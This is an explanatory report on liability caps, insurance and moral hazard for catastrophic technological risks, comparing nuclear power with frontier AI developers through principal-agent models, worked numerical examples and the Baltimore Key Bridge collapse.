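# Liability caps and moral hazard in insuring catastrophic technological risk: nuclear power and frontier AI

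## What is a liability cap, and who pays for what it leaves out?

A liability cap is a statutory limit on the damages a firm must pay for one accident, however large the harm. Legislatures have given caps to shipowners and to operators of offshore oil platforms and nuclear power plants. Some scholars now want one for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whatever part of the harm the firm does not pay for falls on an insurer, the other firms in its industry, the state, or the people hurt in the accident. How the law divides that cost determines who gets compensated after an accident and how strong a reason the firm has to prevent one.

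People compare nuclear power and frontier AI in this debate because the worst accidents in both fields would be rare, could cost more than the responsible firm owns, and give insurers few past losses to base a price on. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, likens the risks of advanced AI to those of early nuclear power in size and uncertainty, and argues that lawmakers should borrow from the nuclear regime.

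### Liability to strangers

Tort law requires someone who wrongfully harms another person to compensate them, usually with money. After a catastrophe, most claims would come from third parties (people who have no contract with the firm), such as residents downwind of a reactor who never agreed to the risk.

The ordinary rule for such claims is negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff normally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty, breached it by acting carelessly, and thereby caused an injury the law recognises. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. A careful firm that causes a $10 billion disaster therefore owes nothing under negligence but $10 billion under strict liability.

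The economist Steven Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that negligence is the dominant rule, and that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. Negligence is also harder for a court to apply, because the judge has to know how much care the firm should have taken and how much it actually took. Under strict liability, the judge needs to observe only the harm and its cause. Judging the right level of care is especially hard for a new technology, since nobody has yet settled what reasonable care looks like. Nuclear liability laws commonly impose strict liability on the plant's operator.

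In this report, the actor is the firm whose care affects the accident. The actor's stake is the amount it would lose if the accident happened. The risk-bearer is whoever bears the rest of the loss.

### Insurance and moral hazard

Under a liability insurance policy, an insurer agrees to pay the damages an actor owes other people. In return, the actor pays a premium whether or not an accident happens. Suppose an actor has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident for which it would owe $2 billion. Its expected damages are $2 million a year, and an insurer that knew this would charge that much plus something for expenses, profit and the risk that its estimate is wrong. Policies also have a limit, called the policy limit, on how much the insurer will pay. The actor must pay any damages above it.

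Insurance can create moral hazard, which means that a firm has weaker reasons to take care when someone else bears part of the loss and cannot fully observe that care. If the insurer could see every precaution, it would charge careless firms more, and safety would pay for itself in lower premiums. Shavell shows that in this case a fully insured firm takes just as much care as an uninsured one that could pay for all the harm. If the insurer cannot see precautions, full cover would leave the firm with little to lose, so the typical policy covers only part of the loss. Even with partial cover, the firm still tends to take less care than is ideal.

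Many countries delayed the sale of liability insurance for decades because they worried about moral hazard, and the Soviet Union did not allow it at all. Shavell concludes that selling it is socially desirable in the basic models, because injurers gain from it and victims, who receive full damages either way, lose nothing. The argument needs changing, he adds, where injurers cannot pay in full, and catastrophic accidents fall into this category.

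Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that how much moral hazard a policy creates depends mostly on its limit. To reduce moral hazard, insurers can make the policyholder pay the first part of any claim (a deductible), inspect its operations, base its premium on its record and practices, or refuse to cover it unless it follows certain safety standards. These measures cost money, and an insurer will not always find them worth using.

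### A cap, an empty treasury and a contract clause

Even without a cap, a firm can in practice pay no more than it owns. If a court orders a company with $4 billion in assets to pay $10 billion, the victims cannot collect the other $6 billion from it, and its shareholders do not normally have to make up the difference. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, a slightly misleading term because the firm can still lose everything it owns. Shavell considers the problem of substantial importance because firms and individuals often cause harm well beyond their assets, and lists remedies that do not depend on the firm's wealth after the event, including safety regulation and minimum asset requirements.

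Both a statutory cap and a firm's assets limit what victims can collect, but the cap changes only when the legislature changes it, while the assets rise and fall with the firm's fortunes. A cap below the firm's assets lets it survive an accident that would otherwise have bankrupted it. A cap above them has no effect on its own, because the firm runs out of money before it reaches the cap. Such a cap increases the money available to victims only if the law also requires the firm to carry insurance up to that amount.

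A liability clause in a contract limits what a company owes only to people who accepted the contract. The clause in OpenAI's *EU Terms of Use*, for instance, caps the company's liability under those terms at the greater of $100 and the amount the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months, so far as the applicable law permits. The cap doesn't apply to a hospital that never accepted the terms and loses its records because a criminal used the model to attack its network. In principle, the hospital can sue in tort for the whole loss, though its case may be hard to prove.

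### A $10 billion accident

Suppose a firm with $4 billion in assets causes an accident that does $10 billion of harm to third parties, and a court finds the firm liable for all of the harm. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Arrangement | The firm pays | Its insurer pays | Others bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no insurance | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| $2 billion cap, no insurance | 2 | 0 | 8 |
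| $2 billion cap, $2 billion of insurance | only its premium | 2 | 8 |

Every row adds up to 10. The cap shifts $2 billion of the loss from the firm to the last column, which the victims bear unless the state or someone else covers it. The firm has $2 billion left after the second accident, but would have nothing left after the first.

In this example, insurance under the cap does nothing for the victims. They receive $2 billion in both the second and third rows, and the insurer's money replaces the firm's. With insurance but no cap, the insurer pays $2 billion, the firm pays a further $4 billion of its own, and others bear $4 billion. So the same policy can either add to the money available or only relieve the firm, depending on where the cap is set. In practice, the insured firm would still bear some cost, since it might owe a deductible and would face higher premiums afterwards.

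The table assumes the same accident in every row, so it does not show whether the firm in the third row, with almost nothing to lose, would have been as careful as the firm in the first. It also does not show whether a cap makes much difference to a firm that could not have paid in full anyway. Nuclear laws further divide the last column into layers, which other reactor owners and sometimes the state pay in turn.

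### The ship and the bridge

Shipping has an older liability cap. Under the American Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, a shipowner can limit what it owes for property damage to the value of the ship after the voyage, plus what the voyage earned, so the more badly the ship is damaged, the less money is available for claims. After the Titanic sank, its owner paid $664,000 against claims of more than $16 million, according to McGraw Hill's *The Baltimore Bridge Collapse* (2024), or about four cents on the dollar.

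Congress passed the law to encourage investment in shipping by protecting owners on land from the mistakes of crews they could not supervise. The Congressional Research Service's *The Baltimore Bridge Collapse and the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851* (2024) explains that an owner must prove it lacked "privity or knowledge" of the fault behind the accident. The cap usually still applies after a captain's error in navigation, but the owner can lose it if the crew was incompetent or the ship had a defect that a diligent owner would have found. If the cap holds, claimants share the fund in proportion to their claims, with a separate minimum for injury and death claims that is tied to the ship's tonnage. Some courts have called the arrangement anachronistic, partly because it predates modern insurance and the widespread use of limited-liability corporations. Its defenders reply that most shipping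 nations have something similar.

On March 26, 2024, the container ship Dali lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. The Justice Department put the damage at $5 billion or more, according to MarineLink's *Historic Settlement Finalized for Dali Allision with Francis Scott Key Bridge*. The ship's owner and operator asked the court to cap their liability at about $43.7 million, less than 1% of that amount.

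The court never ruled on that request with respect to Maryland's claims because the state settled for $2.25 billion in May 2026, shortly before trial. The settlement is more than fifty times the cap but less than half of the damage. According to *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, 2026), the state looked at the companies' resources, including their insurance limits, and concluded that it could not get more from them. By that account, the companies' ability to pay mattered at least as much as the statute, though the risk of winning only a share of $43.7 million at trial must also have influenced the state's lawyers.

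Much of the remainder falls on taxpayers. In December 2024 Congress committed to paying the full cost of a new bridge, with insurance and lawsuit proceeds going towards reimbursement, according to CBS News' *Key Bridge rebuild will be entirely funded by federal government*. The estimate was then about $2 billion, but it has since risen to between $4.3 billion and $5.2 billion, as CBS News' *Maryland finalizes $2.25 billion settlement with owners, operators of ship* reports. Even if the whole $2.25 billion settlement went to the bridge, $2 billion to $3 billion would remain uncovered. The bridge's own property insurance was also capped, and paid the state the maximum of $350 million, according to The Maritime Executive's *Maryland Reaches Settlement in Principle with Owner/Operator of Dali* (2026).

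Private businesses fared worse. Simpson (2026) reports in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* that on August 25, 2026 the judge dismissed most of the remaining claims for economic loss. The judge relied on a 1927 Supreme Court decision that bars claimants from recovering such losses unless the accident damaged their own property. Longshoremen, exporters and a sugar firm were among those whose claims failed. They or their insurers bear the loss, but not because of the 1851 cap, since a firm with no cap and unlimited money would also have owed them nothing.

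### Compensation and prevention

The law can divide a loss to compensate the people who were harmed, to prevent harm by giving the actor a reason to avoid causing it, or both. (Tort law also punishes, but damages meant purely as punishment are unusual.) People who argue about caps often have different purposes in mind, which is easy to miss because a single payment from a solvent firm to its victims serves both.

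They come apart readily enough. If the state paid every victim in full out of general taxation and asked nothing of the firm, compensation would be complete and the firm would have no financial reason to take care. A fine equal to the harm, which the firm paid to the treasury, would do the reverse. Negligence itself is a less obvious case. In Shavell's simplest model, where courts set the standard of care correctly and make no mistakes, every firm meets the standard because that is cheaper than paying damages. Some accidents happen all the same, and their victims get nothing, since no firm was careless. The rule has produced the right level of care and no compensation whatever. (It still allows too much of the risky activity, because a careful firm pays for its precautions and not for the accidents that remain.)

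Shavell argues that liability must be justified largely by the harm it prevents. He cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, courts and other costs for every dollar a victim receives. Insurance that people buy against their own losses compensates them far more cheaply. If compensation were the only aim, it would be better to abolish liability and let potential victims insure themselves. This argument is strong for ordinary accidents but weaker for catastrophes, because private insurance may not be available at the scale needed. In that case, who compensates the victims is important in itself, apart from any effect on prevention.

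The law could set a cap of $6 billion for the firm with $4 billion in the earlier example and require it to insure for the full $6 billion. Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI developers, with a cap well above what the firm could pay from its own funds, backed by compulsory insurance. After a $10 billion accident, the insurer would pay $6 billion and others would bear the remaining $4 billion, leaving the victims $2 billion better off than with no cap and no insurance. But the firm would stand to lose little more than its premium, rather than $4 billion. Whether it would take more or less care than before depends on how well the insurer can observe its precautions and how much the premium changes with them.

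## How much of a large loss must an actor bear to take care?

An actor can have enough reason to prevent an accident without bearing the whole loss. How much it must bear depends on what care costs and how far care lowers the chance of an accident. Economists work out the amount with a principal-agent model, in which an agent (here, the actor) makes a choice that affects a principal (the risk-bearer), who cannot see exactly what the agent chose.

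### The one-period model

Two papers from 1979 helped to establish the model. Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, studied a loss of one fixed size, first where the insurer does not observe care and then where it does. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, allowed for outcomes of any size and asked what a contract should depend on when the principal cannot see the agent's effort. Events run in a fixed order:

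1. A contract or a statute sets a payment rule, which fixes how much of each possible loss the actor will pay.
2. The actor chooses how much care to take. Care costs it something, and nobody else sees the choice.
3. An accident happens or it doesn't. Care lowers the probability, and may also lower the size of the loss.
4. The actor pays its share under the rule, and the risk-bearer carries the rest.

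The rule can depend only on things that both sides observe, so it cannot excuse the actor for having been careful if nobody can tell whether it was. The model also assumes that both sides agree on the probabilities, that the actor can pay whatever the rule requires, and that the two never deal with each other again. An actor that cannot pay in full, or that fears losing future business, needs a separate analysis.

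An insurance contract sets how much of a loss the actor bears by agreement between the two sides, while a legislature or court sets it when the loss falls on third parties. The actor chooses how careful to be in the same way in both cases, because it considers only the cost of care and what it would have to pay after an accident.

### The smallest stake that works

Suppose the actor faces a yes-or-no choice. Care costs *c* a year and lowers the yearly probability of an accident from *p₀* to *p₁*. If an accident happens, the actor loses its stake, *s*. A careless actor expects to lose *p₀s* a year, and a careful one expects to spend *c* + *p₁s*. The actor therefore takes care if

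*s* ≥ *c* / (*p₀* − *p₁*).

Suppose care costs a firm $10 million a year and cuts the annual probability of a large loss from 2% to 1%. For care to be worth its cost, the firm must stand to lose at least $10 million divided by 0.01, or $1 billion. With exactly $1 billion at stake, a careless firm expects to lose $20 million a year. A careful firm spends $10 million on care and expects to lose another $10 million, so its total is the same. With more than $1 billion at stake, the careful firm's total is lower.

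The size of the loss does not appear in the condition, but it does affect whether the care is worth buying. If the accident would do $10 billion of harm, the care is clearly worth buying, since $10 million of care prevents $100 million of expected harm. The actor will take that care if it bears a tenth of the loss. The share it must bear equals the cost of care divided by the expected harm that care prevents, so the share is small when care prevents far more harm than it costs and approaches the whole loss when the two are nearly equal.

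Real firms choose among many precautions, and once they have taken the most cost-effective ones, each further dollar buys less safety. The firm below could buy three precautions in turn, each for $10 million a year, to prevent a $10 billion accident.

| Precaution | Yearly probability before and after | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|
| Backup pumps | 2% to 1% | $1 billion |
| Extra inspections | 1% to 0.8% | $5 billion |
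| A second control room | 0.8% to 0.7% | $10 billion |

A firm with $2 billion at stake buys only the pumps. It skips the inspections, which would prevent $20 million of expected harm for $10 million, because they would save the firm itself only $4 million. The firm has reason to buy every precaution that is worth its cost only if it bears the full loss (the control room just breaks even). A firm with a partial stake may therefore take the most valuable precautions and still be less careful than it should be.

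To set a partial stake well, a legislature also has to know how much care costs and how much it reduces the risk. If the pumps lowered the probability by only a quarter of a percentage point, the necessary stake would be $4 billion, and a firm with a legal stake of $1 billion would not install them. The firm acts on its own estimate of the risk, so one that believes its pumps are half as effective as they are needs twice the stake.

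### Actors that can bear the whole loss

A risk-neutral actor cares only about its average costs, so a 1% chance of losing $10 billion is no worse to it than a certain bill of $100 million. If it also has enough money to pay, the simplest rule is to make it bear the whole loss.

Shavell sets out the reason in *Liability for Accidents*. An actor that must pay for all the harm it causes chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident and *h* is the harm. That sum is also the total expected cost to society, so the actor picks the socially best level of care out of self-interest. The result also holds if there are many kinds of precaution, or if care changes how bad accidents are as well as how often they happen. Under full liability, the legislature therefore doesn't need the estimates that a partial stake requires. Holmstrom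 excludes risk-neutral agents from his analysis because moral hazard can be avoided with them, a point he credits to the economists Milton Harris and Artur Raviv.

Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral, because a large firm already spreads its risks across its operations. If so, it is odd that such firms buy insurance at all. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, suggest that they often buy it for the insurer's expertise in managing risk rather than for protection against losses. The assumption of risk neutrality looks weakest for a founder or family with most of their wealth in a single firm.

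The assumption that the actor can pay fails more often. In the standard model, the agent can end up owing the principal money after doing the work, which Martin (2020), in *The Risk-Sharing problem under limited liability constraints in a single-period model*, considers unrealistic. A judgment-proof firm, which has too few assets to pay the damages it owes, cannot bear the whole loss under any liability rule.

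### Why a risk-averse actor should bear only part

A risk-averse actor would rather pay somewhat more on average than face a small chance of a ruinous loss. A family that owns a firm worth $5 billion and minds any given percentage loss equally, however rich it is at the time (economists call this logarithmic utility), would buy the backup pumps if it stood to lose at least about $910 million. That is slightly less than a risk-neutral firm would need to have at stake, because the family minds each further dollar of loss more than the one before.

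For this family, the burden of a risk grows much faster than the amount at stake. A 1% chance of losing $910 million is as bad as a certain loss of about $10 million, only a little more than the average loss of $9.1 million. A 1% chance of losing $4.9 billion, which would nearly wipe the family out, is as bad as a certain loss of about $190 million, almost four times the average loss of $49 million.

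An insurer with a large and varied business can carry the same risk for little more than the average loss, so both sides gain if the insurer takes some of it. If the insurer could observe how much care the actor takes, they would divide the loss purely by how well each tolerates risk. *Analysis of the Risk-Sharing Principal-Agent problem through the Reverse-Hölder inequality* (Martin and Réveillac, 2019) models a case like this, in which the principal (here, the insurer) dictates the effort of the agent (the actor). In that model, an agent nine times as risk-averse as the principal carries a tenth of any variation in the result. With a risk-neutral insurer, the actor would carry none.

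Parra and Winter show that when the insurer cannot see how much care the actor takes, the best contract always covers some of the loss but never all of it. If the actor has no insurance, the first dollar of cover relieves it of some risk. That dollar may also make the actor slightly less careful, but this costs the insurer almost nothing because the insurer is carrying almost none of the loss. If the actor is fully insured, it is equally rich with or without an accident, so making it bear the first dollar of a loss adds negligible risk. The extra care that results saves money on the entire loss, which the insurer is paying.

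These two results assume a risk-averse actor that buys a single policy from competing insurers, who charge just enough to cover their expected payments. They also depend heavily on the assumption that the actor adjusts its care smoothly as its share of the loss changes. In the yes-or-no example, a firm with $500 million at stake still buys no pumps, so it bears risk without taking any more care. It would be better to insure the firm fully or to raise its stake enough that it buys the pumps. *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (1988) shows more generally that effort can jump when the terms of a policy change slightly, and that it need not move steadily in one direction. Raising a liability cap by a tenth may therefore increase care a great deal or not at all.

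A related objection is that the mathematics relies on assumptions that may not hold. Holmstrom and Parra and Winter find the best contract by assuming that the actor's best choice is the point where a little more care would neither help nor hurt the actor. Parra and Winter describe the conditions that guarantee this as strong. Holmstrom also has to assume that the actor has only one best choice, and admits that he cannot show when this is true.

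### What the charge should depend on

Once the actor bears only part of the risk, the rule has to settle which losses it pays for. Parra and Winter apply Holmstrom's answer to insurance. For each possible loss *x*, the best rule satisfies

*u′*(*W*(*x*)) × [1 + *μ ℓ*(*x*)] = *λ*.

*W*(*x*) is the wealth the actor has left after a loss of *x* and the insurer's payment. *u′* is the value to the actor of one more dollar, which rises as the actor gets poorer. *ℓ*(*x*), the likelihood ratio, is the proportional change in the probability of a loss of *x* when the actor takes slightly more care. *λ* and *μ* are positive constants, and *μ* would be zero if the insurer could observe how much care the actor takes.

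If a little more care makes a loss much less likely, *ℓ*(*x*) is well below zero and the bracket is small. *u′* must then be large, so the rule must leave the actor poorer after that loss. If care does not affect how likely an outcome is, *ℓ*(*x*) is zero and there is no reason to penalise the actor for it. The charge therefore rises with the strength of the evidence that the actor was careless.

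The same logic applies to evidence other than the loss, such as an inspection report. Holmstrom's informativeness result proves that adding a signal to the contract can make both sides better off if and only if the signal provides information about care that the outcome alone does not. This holds however unreliable the signal is, as long as it costs nothing to obtain.

He illustrates the problem with a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs before it breaks down. In the numerical example, an owner who sees only the running time gets half the effort she would get if she could watch the repairman work. If she can also find out whether his work could have affected the part that failed, she should pay him more when it couldn't have.

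Evidence of whether a firm took care can also reduce the amount it must stand to lose. Suppose an investigator looks into every accident and judges correctly nine times in ten whether the firm had installed the backup pumps, and the firm pays only if blamed. A careless firm now has a 1.8% chance of paying each year (2% times 0.9), and a careful firm has a 0.1% chance (1% times 0.1). The charge needed to make the pumps worth installing falls from $1 billion to about $590 million, which is $10 million divided by the difference between those chances, 0.017. The careful firm's expected payment falls from $10 million a year to about $0.6 million. With a perfect investigator, the charge would be $500 million.

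Holmstrom's result does not show how much a signal is worth, and investigations cost money. He notes that the parties can save money by investigating only after bad results or at random. Even a perfect signal adds nothing when a risk-neutral actor can pay for the whole loss, because the actor already takes the right amount of care.

### When the size of the loss is beyond the actor's control

A loss is exogenous if the actor cannot influence some feature of it, which may be its size or whether it occurs. These two cases call for different rules.

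Suppose care halves the probability of a toxic release but doesn't affect the harm, which is equally likely to be $2 billion or $18 billion, depending on the wind. Care then halves the probability of both outcomes, so an $18 billion accident is no stronger evidence of carelessness than a $2 billion one. In the formula, *ℓ*(*x*) is the same for every accident.

The risk-bearer could charge the firm a flat $1 billion after any accident, or 10% of the harm, which would be $200 million or $1.8 billion depending on the wind. Both charges average $1 billion, so a risk-neutral firm would take the same care under either. A risk-averse firm would prefer the flat charge, since the percentage adds risk from the wind without increasing care. Holmstrom concludes that a deductible alone is the best policy here, provided the insurer is risk-neutral. For an accident smaller than the deductible, the actor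 pays the whole loss, since nobody can make it report one. A risk-averse insurer would also want the actor to share the risk of a large loss, but only to spread the risk, since this would not make the actor more careful.

A liability cap resembles this deductible because the actor pays the same amount for any harm above the cap. The theory offers some support for a cap, but only under narrow conditions: the actor is risk-averse, its care does not affect the size of the accident, and the cap is at least as large as the loss it must face to take the precautions that matter. For a risk-neutral firm that could pay for all the harm, a flat charge has no advantage over full liability, and the legislature might set it too low.

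### When the actor cannot prevent the accident either

If care changes neither the probability of an accident nor its size, then *p₀* − *p₁* is zero and no stake, however large, will induce the actor to take care. Holmstrom gives the example of a natural disaster that destroys a crop. He argues that the farm workers should bear none of the loss beyond the share they would take to spread the risk.

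There can still be a reason to hold a firm liable for harm that more care would not have prevented, because the firm could have done less of the risky activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, considered the level of activity, meaning how much of it an actor undertakes, as well as care.

Suppose a proposed plant would earn its owner $6 million a year but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm, and no precaution would help. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so society is better off without the plant. An owner that had to pay for all the harm would not build it. Under a $1 billion cap, the owner would expect to pay only $1 million a year and would build it, leaving others with an expected loss of $9 million a year. The cap therefore has no effect on care, but it leads the owner to build a plant whose expected harm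 exceeds its earnings. This result assumes that the owner is risk-neutral and, without the cap, could pay for all the harm.

In practice, an actor can usually affect its chance of suffering a large loss. A company that can build away from a fault line can reduce the chance that an earthquake will wreck its plant, even though it has no influence over earthquakes. Such a loss is not exogenous, because its probability depends on the company's choices, so the share of the loss that the company must bear affects how much care it takes.

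In his analysis of AI insurance, Trout concentrates on care and mostly sets activity aside, because insurers find care harder to assess and so harder to influence. This is a reasonable way to test what insurers can do, but it leaves open whether developers would train or release fewer systems if they bore more of the risk that remains after every sensible precaution.

### When care also limits the damage

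Some precautions reduce the harm an accident does without making the accident less likely. A containment building, for instance, can keep most of the radioactive material inside if a reactor core melts.

Suppose a reactor has a 1% chance of an accident each year whatever its operator does, and the harm is again either $2 billion or $18 billion. Without containment, nine accidents in ten are large. With containment, which costs $10 million a year, only one in ten is. The building prevents $128 million of expected harm a year, so it is well worth its cost. Under a flat charge, however, the operator has no reason to pay for it, since it would owe the same amount with or without the building. The operator will pay for containment only if the charge for a large accident exceeds the charge for a small one by *d*, where

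0.01 × 0.8 × *d* ≥ $10 million.

The difference in what the operator owes after the two accidents must therefore be at least $1.25 billion. A $2 billion cap creates no difference, because the operator owes $2 billion after either accident. The operator would therefore not add containment, even though the cap is twice the stake that secured the backup pumps. If the operator must pay for all harm up to the cap, the cap has to be at least $3.25 billion. When care affects both the chance and the severity of an accident, the best rule generally combines a fixed charge with an additional share of the loss.

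Parra and Winter find that if care affects only the size of the loss, the best insurance contract covers small losses in full and leaves the actor a share of losses above some critical amount. This is nearly the opposite of a deductible. They concede that such contracts do not appear in practice, and conclude only that deductibles are a relatively poor tool where the actor's main contribution is to limit damage.

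The actor's share should rise with the loss only if larger losses are stronger evidence of carelessness. Parra and Winter give an example where they are not, with four possible losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4. An actor that takes no care faces probabilities of 10%, 40%, 10% and 40%, and more care moves these towards 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%. Losses of 2 and 4 are then evidence of carelessness, while losses of 1 and 3 are evidence of care, so the best contract makes the actor bear more of a loss of 2 than of a loss of 3. Economists usually assume that such cases don't arise, which seems reasonable for most accidents, since better precautions tend to make the worst outcomes the least likely.

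A charge that varies with the loss also requires someone to measure the loss. If an insurer can confirm that an accident happened but not how much harm it did, it can offer only a fixed payment. An actor insured this way against its own losses bears any further loss in full, and therefore has an incentive to limit it. But when the loss falls on strangers and a court cannot measure it, the court can impose only a fixed charge, which gives the actor no incentive to limit the damage.

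## What does a cap do to care when the actor could not pay in full anyway?

A cap above an actor's assets does not change how much care the actor takes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that an actor whose assets are worth less than the harm it might cause treats an accident as if the harm were equal to those assets. Someone with $30,000 takes the same care whether an accident would make him liable for $30,000 or $100,000.

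Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, treat a statutory cap like limited assets, as a ceiling on what the actor pays. The actor therefore stands to pay the smallest of the harm it causes, its assets and the cap.

Assets here means whatever a court can reach. A parent company that runs its riskiest business through a subsidiary with little money has little to lose unless the court can also collect from the parent. Shavell suggests extending liability to the parent, and expects this to reduce risk to the degree that the parent has money of its own to lose and can control what the subsidiary does. If the parent is liable, a cap that exceeds the subsidiary's assets may still be well below the parent's, in which case it limits how much the parent can lose.

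### A $20 billion accident

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any reactor or AI system. A risk-neutral firm could cause an accident that does $20 billion of harm, and it is strictly liable. If it spends *x* a year on care, the yearly probability of the accident is

*p*(*x*) = 10% × exp(−*x* / $20 million).

With no care the probability is 10%, and every further $14 million or so of spending halves it. The firm chooses *x* to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*s*, where *s* is its stake. It stops spending when one more dollar of care would save it exactly one dollar of expected damages, which happens when

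*p* = $20 million / *s*.

Halving the stake therefore doubles the probability of an accident. In the table, the total cost to society is the spending on care plus the expected harm, whoever bears it.

| Stake | Yearly probability | Care (a year) | Expected harm (a year) | Total cost to society (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | $92 million | $20 million | $112 million |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | $78 million | $40 million | $118 million |
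| $5 billion | 0.4% | $64 million | $80 million | $144 million |
| $2 billion | 1% | $46 million | $200 million | $246 million |
| $1 billion | 2% | $32 million | $400 million | $432 million |
| $200 million or less | 10% | none | $2 billion | $2 billion |

A firm with $2 billion in assets is in the fourth row with either a $10 billion cap or no cap. Spending another $1 million on care would prevent nearly $10 million of expected harm but save the firm slightly less than $1 million. A $1 billion cap would move this firm down a row and double the risk of an accident. For a firm with $20 billion or more in assets, a $2 billion cap makes an accident ten times as likely.

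A firm that bears half of the harm costs society only $6 million a year more than one that bears all of it, because the care it gives up would have reduced expected harm by only slightly more than it cost. The losses grow quickly as the firm's share falls further, as the lower rows of the table show.

A cap that starts out harmless can also begin to weaken care as a firm grows. Suppose the legislature sets a $5 billion cap when the firm has $2 billion in assets. If those assets later reach $20 billion, the probability of an accident would fall to 0.1% without the cap, but only to 0.4% with it.

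A small stake affects the level of activity as well as care. With $2 billion at stake, the firm spends $46 million a year on care and expects to pay $20 million in damages, so the activity costs it $66 million. The firm will carry on if the activity earns more than that, even though it costs society $246 million.

The problem is smaller under negligence. Suppose a court requires the ideal $92 million of care a year and can tell whether the firm spent it. A firm that complies owes nothing beyond that spending. In this model, complying is cheaper than being careless for any firm with at least about $7.4 billion at stake, little more than a third of the harm. Under strict liability, a firm with $7.4 billion at stake would spend only $72 million. A $10 billion cap would therefore leave a rich firm's care unchanged under negligence but double the risk under strict liability. This advantage of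 negligence depends on courts knowing the right level of care, and nuclear laws commonly use strict liability anyway.

There is some evidence that firms behave as the theory predicts. Trout calls the evidence from environmental accidents strong, citing research by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins on long-term hazards and by Judson Boomhower on oil drilling. Those industries contain many small operators, so the findings may not apply to very large companies.

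Frontier AI developers vary widely in what they could pay. In 2025 Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability was extremely unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, each with net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but he found it entirely plausible that it would bankrupt many of the start-ups. He was unsure about OpenAI, whose investors might have provided the money or might have fled. Valuations have risen a great deal since then, but a court can only collect what a company owns. Much of what a start-up owns is software and know-how, which may fetch little in a bankruptcy, and its staff can leave.

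### Losses above the cap

As with the containment building, making an accident less severe saves the actor nothing unless the harm falls below its stake. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest give an example in which the actor has assets of 100 and faces a 10% chance of an accident. If it drops a precaution and the harm rises from 120 to 240, the expected harm rises from 12 to 24, but the actor's expected payment stays at 10. If dropping the precaution had instead doubled the probability, the expected harm would have risen by the same amount, but the expected payment would have risen to 20. An actor with a small stake therefore still has some reason to prevent accidents but may have none to limit their severity.

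In the $20 billion model, a firm with $2 billion at stake would spend nothing on an emergency shutdown system that reduced the harm to $3 billion, even though the system would prevent $170 million of expected harm a year.

The actor may also spend more on preventing accidents because it spends nothing on containing them. Suppose a better shutdown system costs $30 million a year and cuts the harm from an accident to $1 billion. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would buy the system. It would then need to spend only $32 million a year on prevention, because an accident would do much less harm. Its total cost, including expected damages, would be $82 million a year.

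If the firm's liability is capped at $2 billion, it skips the system. It then spends $46 million on prevention and expects to pay $20 million in damages, a total of $66 million, compared with $82 million if it buys the system. Each accident does twenty times as much harm as in the ideal arrangement, and the cost to society is $246 million rather than $82 million. Accidents happen half as often (1% a year rather than 2%), so a regulator who only counted them would conclude that the capped firm was safer. The cap would have to be about $4.5 billion before the firm bought the system, even though an accident would then do only $1 billion of harm.

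### Can a small stake lead to too much care?

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard 1990) showed that an actor that might go bankrupt may take too much care or too little, and that its care does not always rise with its wealth. This is because care and damages are paid from the same money. If a firm spends a dollar on care and then has an accident that bankrupts it, the victims collect a dollar less. The victims therefore pay for part of the firm's care, which makes care cheaper for the firm.

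The discount equals the probability of the accident. If an accident has a 30% chance of happening, a dollar of care costs the firm 70 cents. At 0.1%, it costs 99.9 cents. Spending on care also leaves the firm with less to lose, which weakens its incentive to take care. In the $20 billion model, a firm with $2 billion in assets takes very slightly less care if it pays for care out of those assets. The discount leads firms in the model to overspend by at most about $20,000 a year, on top of $92 million. Trout, drawing on a later remark of Shavell's, likewise argues that the effect fades as accidents become rarer and would not offset a firm's small stake in catastrophic risks.

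Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest give this discount as one of two reasons for excessive care in the published version of their paper, *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* (2006). The other is the substitution in the shutdown example, where the firm overspends on prevention because it has given up on containment. The substitution does not depend on the accident being likely. It also arises under a statutory cap, but the discount does not, because a firm that could pay up to the cap owes the same amount however much it has spent on care.

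### An expected rescue

A firm that expects the government to rescue it after a disaster has, in effect, an unwritten cap. Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets sees an even chance that, after a $20 billion accident, the government would step in and limit its loss to $2 billion. Without a rescue it would lose all $10 billion, so its average loss would be $6 billion. In the model, the prospect of rescue raises the yearly probability of an accident from 0.2% to 0.33%.

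Economists call the effect charity hazard. According to Trout, it arises because governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave the victims of a major disaster without help. But help for victims affects the firm's care differently from help for the firm itself. If an accident would take everything a firm owns, relief for the victims beyond that amount does not change what the firm loses. The firm has less to lose only if the state pays some of the damages the firm could have paid, supports the firm with cheap loans or contracts, or cleans up without billing it.

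After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the companies involved relied on the government's emergency services and funds. Trout's brief look at the case suggests that little of this help was free to them in the end. A government can try to recover its costs from a solvent firm that is plainly responsible, so the spill is weak evidence about what would happen if the firm were close to failing or the state thought it indispensable.

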